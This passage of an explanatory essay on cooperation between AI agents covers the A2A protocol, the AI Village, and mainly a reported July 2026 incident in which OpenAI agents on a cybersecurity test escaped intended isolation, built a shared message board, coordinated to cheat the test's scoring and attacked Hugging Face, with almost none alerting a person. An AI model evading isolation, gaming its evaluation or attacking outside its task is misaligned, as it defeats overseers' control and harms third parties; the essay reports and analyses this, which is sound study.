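With A2A, the haulier publishes an "agent card" at a fixed web address. The card lists the agent's name, operator and skills, and specifies where to send requests and how senders prove their identity. The wholesaler's purchasing agent reads the card, finds a skill such as "schedule a delivery" and sends a task. The haulier's agent can report that it is working on the task, ask for more information or return a result. Neither agent needs information about the other's model or software.

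The protocol provides several conditions for reciprocity. An agent can recognise a partner it has dealt with before, ask it for something specific and check whether it delivered. But the protocol gives neither agent a motive to do more than the task.

Agent cards also contain no record of past conduct. A card describes what the operator says its agent can do, and a digital signature can prove who issued the card, but neither shows whether earlier deliveries arrived. Firms can keep their own records of partners they know. To judge strangers, they would need a shared reputation system built on top of the protocol, and Moltbook's karma shows that a reputation score can exist without measuring anything useful. A2A also lets agents hide their inner workings, which protects trade secrets but rules out agreements that depend on reading a partner's code.

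Both standards have wide support. More than 150 organisations back A2A, and in December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools and data to agents. Many companies have therefore prepared for agents to connect, but these figures do not measure how often agents from different companies deal with each other. A firm can use A2A entirely among its own agents.

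### Models from several developers in one village

The AI Village is a rare chance to watch models from different developers work together. AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public, started it in April 2025. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and they all share a group chat. The organisers set a goal, and the agents work on it for days or weeks while anyone can watch. The first agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's models joined later.

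The agents' first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. They divided up jobs such as setting up a donation page and posting on social media, and raised about $2,000. In a later task, they wrote a story and organised a reading in a San Francisco park that about two dozen people attended. They also spread each other's mistakes, at one point spending hours on a contact list that one of them had made up.

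The websites, donors and guests were real, and so were the differences between the models. But the agents shared a goal from the start, so helping one another was part of the job and none of them had a reason to defect. Some viewers also gave the agents advice in the chat during the fundraiser. The Village did not repeat the fundraiser or run it without the chat for comparison, so it is impossible to say whether the agents raised more together than the best of them would have raised alone.

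## An incident report: OpenAI agents that set up a message board in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Unlike the agents in the AI Village, they started with no group chat or shared goal. Each had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 still found a way to exchange messages, and they went on to cheat on the test and attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

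METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents communicated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. These agents were not built separately. About 95% of those in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

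### From a request to a division of labour

One agent had spent hours on a task before concluding that nobody could complete it in the way the instructions required. It had noticed signs of other agents working in parallel and reasoned that some might have the same or a related task. Late on 8 July, it posted a short message asking for ideas.

Other agents soon found the message and worked out how to reply. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

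Much of the demand for help came from agents with impossible tasks, since an agent that could finish its task quickly had little reason to seek out other agents. According to OpenAI's report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to take part if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning.

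Agents very often posted questions and requests on the first evening, but later they increasingly posted what they had found. METR sorted the messages by their opening words. Excluding files and messages that fitted no category, about 53% of the messages sent by 13 July shared information or ideas (including replies and thanks), 27% asked for something and 5% organised the work.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so it could keep working for longer. It asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit and collaborate. The founder wrote in its reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research, and sent the notes.

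The newcomer became the most important early coordinator. It divided the work into projects and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those sent on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. Nobody had appointed it, but it had the founder's notes and plenty of time. Other coordinators took over as the group's projects changed.

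METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. But during the period METR studied, the agents did not find the general method of cheating they were looking for. METR also couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Names, mailboxes and signatures

The agents had no names for each other, so they chose their own, often based on their tasks. Messages to a particular agent usually gave its name and the sender's, and many ended with a label for the recipient to put on its reply, which let the sender find the reply among thousands of other messages. Nearly every message also began with the same two letters, which put it at the top of the list. The founder may have borrowed these letters from an unrelated entry that happened to be there, in which case an accident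 became a convention, as can happen in the naming game.

Agents invented mailboxes at least twice. On the evening of 9 July, one agent set up a separate place for messages addressed to it and announced this on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long. It noted in its reasoning that mailboxes were not the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one. A few minutes later it tried to write to a partner's mailbox, found that the partner didn't have one, and went back to the main list.

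The partner started using the second agent's mailbox about five hours after that, and also created its own. Later that day another agent set up a mailbox, and within minutes another looked at it and copied the idea. The copied mailbox eventually held 124 entries. A mailbox is useful only if another agent uses it too, so the second invention may have succeeded where the first failed because its owner already had a regular partner.

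Agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. A "hold" was a request to leave something alone, an "owner" was responsible for it, and a "veto" was an objection to a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to change the file. The teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, then announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

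The agents could also restrain each other by vetoing plans. One agent asked on the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to some data. Another agent objected that this would manipulate a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But nothing enforced these rules. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead, and some agents ignored holds.

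Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages. Each published a public key and attached to its messages a code that only the holder of the matching private key could have produced. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

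Reciprocity requires being able to recognise a partner, but the agents only began using signatures the day after a large share of them had suddenly stopped running. METR could not establish why they stopped. The agents therefore gave most of the help on the board while any of them could post under any name, which suggests that they weren't keeping careful track of who owed what.

### What the agents gained by helping

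The agents had strong shared interests. Many needed a way to get credit for a task they couldn't complete, and a method that worked for one would probably work for hundreds. An agent that made progress on its own task could post the result with little extra effort. Much of the sharing was therefore close to mutualism. On Moltbook, by contrast, agents had little to gain from each other's posts and mostly ignored them.

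METR had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Agents could give more than one reason: 97 said they wanted to learn about or get access to the scoring of their test, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 25 cited another agent's assignment or a division of labour. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. METR did not check these labels in detail. The labels also cover only one project, so they don't show how often agents had such reasons for answering an ordinary question.

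Shared interests don't fully explain the help, because an agent could have read everyone else's findings while working only on its own task. The investigators looked for such free-riding and didn't notice any. Agents preferred work that was useful for their own tasks, but they usually shared discoveries even when it had no clear benefit for them. They mostly shared information without asking for anything in return, whereas OpenAI's older model o3 had treated it as something to bargain with among copies of itself.

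METR found few explicit trades. In one, two agents each agreed to watch over a file for the other in case one of them crashed. Agents may also have expected the group to repay them in some general way. But some arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended, when they could not expect any repayment. One wrote that it would never see the result but that sending the information would be altruistic.

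These arrangements could also interfere with the scoring of the helper's own task. The agent that first proposed them prepared one for itself, but removed it minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to itself too high for the likely benefit.

### Fairness, pressure and a refusal

Some agents described helping as a matter of fairness. One reasoned that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to others with their own tasks and deadlines. It also noted that its instructions did not tell agents to help each other and that the board was risky.

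The group wanted to run experiments that would probably ruin the chances of whichever agent carried them out. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One agent agreed to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds, and "please honor commit". The volunteer wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness favoured going ahead, and it decided to keep its promise. METR did not confirm that it followed through.

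Another agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left. Others urged it to go ahead, and it eventually concluded "Sacrifice rational" because its own prospects might already be close to zero. Like many of the volunteers, it believed it had seen an answer in a way that would disqualify it.

A simple calculation shows why this belief mattered. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain 3 in total. The sacrifice is worthwhile if the agent values another agent's success at least 1/150 as much as its own. For an agent with a 60% chance of passing, that threshold rises to 1/5. These sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence of altruism than they first appear. The volunteers also feared a check that OpenAI was not running,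 so some may have given up tasks they could have passed.

Agents also tended to do what their peers were doing. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it").

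At least one agent refused to join because it concluded that another agent's actions were malicious. A few others limited what they did for ethical reasons, but METR found none that tried to alert a person and only three to six that considered it. The refusal shows that agents with very similar designs could still respond differently to the same group.

### Reciprocity, kinship or training

Some of this behaviour fits direct reciprocity. Agents had names, dealt with the same partners repeatedly, and occasionally agreed to exchange favours. But reciprocity gives an agent no reason to help when its run is about to end, and some of the agents that gave up the most to help were in that position. They also had the least left to lose, so the timing of their help doesn't rule out that the others hoped to be repaid. A better test would be whether agents stopped helping partners that gave nothing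 back. The investigators didn't notice any free-riders, so they couldn't observe how the group would have treated one.

Nearly all the participants were copies of one model, and some gave up their own chances for the rest, but kin selection could not have produced this help. Passing the test did not create more copies of an agent's model, and no generations of selection took place during the five days on the message board. Copies might also cooperate because each expects the others to reason as it does, but that argument does not appear in the reasoning METR quotes, which is about peers, the group and fairness. When these agents called one another "exact duplicates", they meant that they had the same task.

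Sharing a model may have mattered more for communication. The founder's first message was so short that an outsider would struggle to understand it, but agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. METR suggests this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents from different developers might need to explain themselves more fully.

Training explains more of the willingness to help. OpenAI says it trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its models practise dividing up work through an official communication tool, and OpenAI believes this habit carried over when the tool was unavailable. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels, and the training reinforced this. In one of the model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant,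 but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

The two parts of this training probably had different effects. An agent that finds an answer on an improvised board scores higher, but the agent that posted it usually doesn't, so rewarding such finds would mainly teach agents to look for messages and ask questions. Practice with the official tool better explains why they answered, because agents using that tool are working on parts of the same job.

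The history of the boards also suggests a learned habit. In May, an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file, and more agents began exchanging notes the next day. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, which erased the messages, but agents started two new boards on 8 July. The founder of the larger board did not know about the other, which was about five hours older. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, left by agents, probably a different group, while sharing answers to web-search tasks. OpenAI then confirmed the incident, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026).

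The repeated inventions make it unlikely that the July board depended on one unusual agent. But they came from copies of one model, so they are not independent evidence that any capable agent would do the same. Most plausibly, training made the agents inclined to collaborate, and impossible tasks gave them something to collaborate on. Nobody designed the board, but OpenAI had deliberately trained the agents to collaborate, so the board was less emergent than cooperation between systems that had never practised working with other agents.

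### Limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on AI systems to read them. Those systems ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR warns that the systems' summaries may make the agents' motives look better, or their coordination more impressive, than they were.

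OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the apparent statements of motive are paraphrases. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The records did not include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had seen a clock. When they checked the method against known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but a few estimates were wrong by hours. These errors make little difference to the account of the board's overall growth, but they could put events in the wrong order when one agent seems to have copied another within minutes.

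The records also cover only agents that used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Many had found it while looking for a way around an impossible task. Their high rate of participation is weak evidence of how many other agents would have helped if they had found the board.

An agent that wrote about fairness might have helped even without thinking about it, because training had made helping likely. Researchers could test this by giving similar agents solvable tasks, or by removing the recruiters, and checking whether the agents still helped. The investigators could not run these tests on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

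Even a perfect record of these events would be weak evidence about separately built systems. The agents ran on two models from one developer, worked on the same kind of task and had no conflict of interest, since one agent's success did not reduce another's score. A haulier's agent and a wholesaler's agent may have none of these advantages. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the behaviour is probably not unique to OpenAI's models. A board where agents from several companies helped each other despite having different goals would be much stronger evidence.
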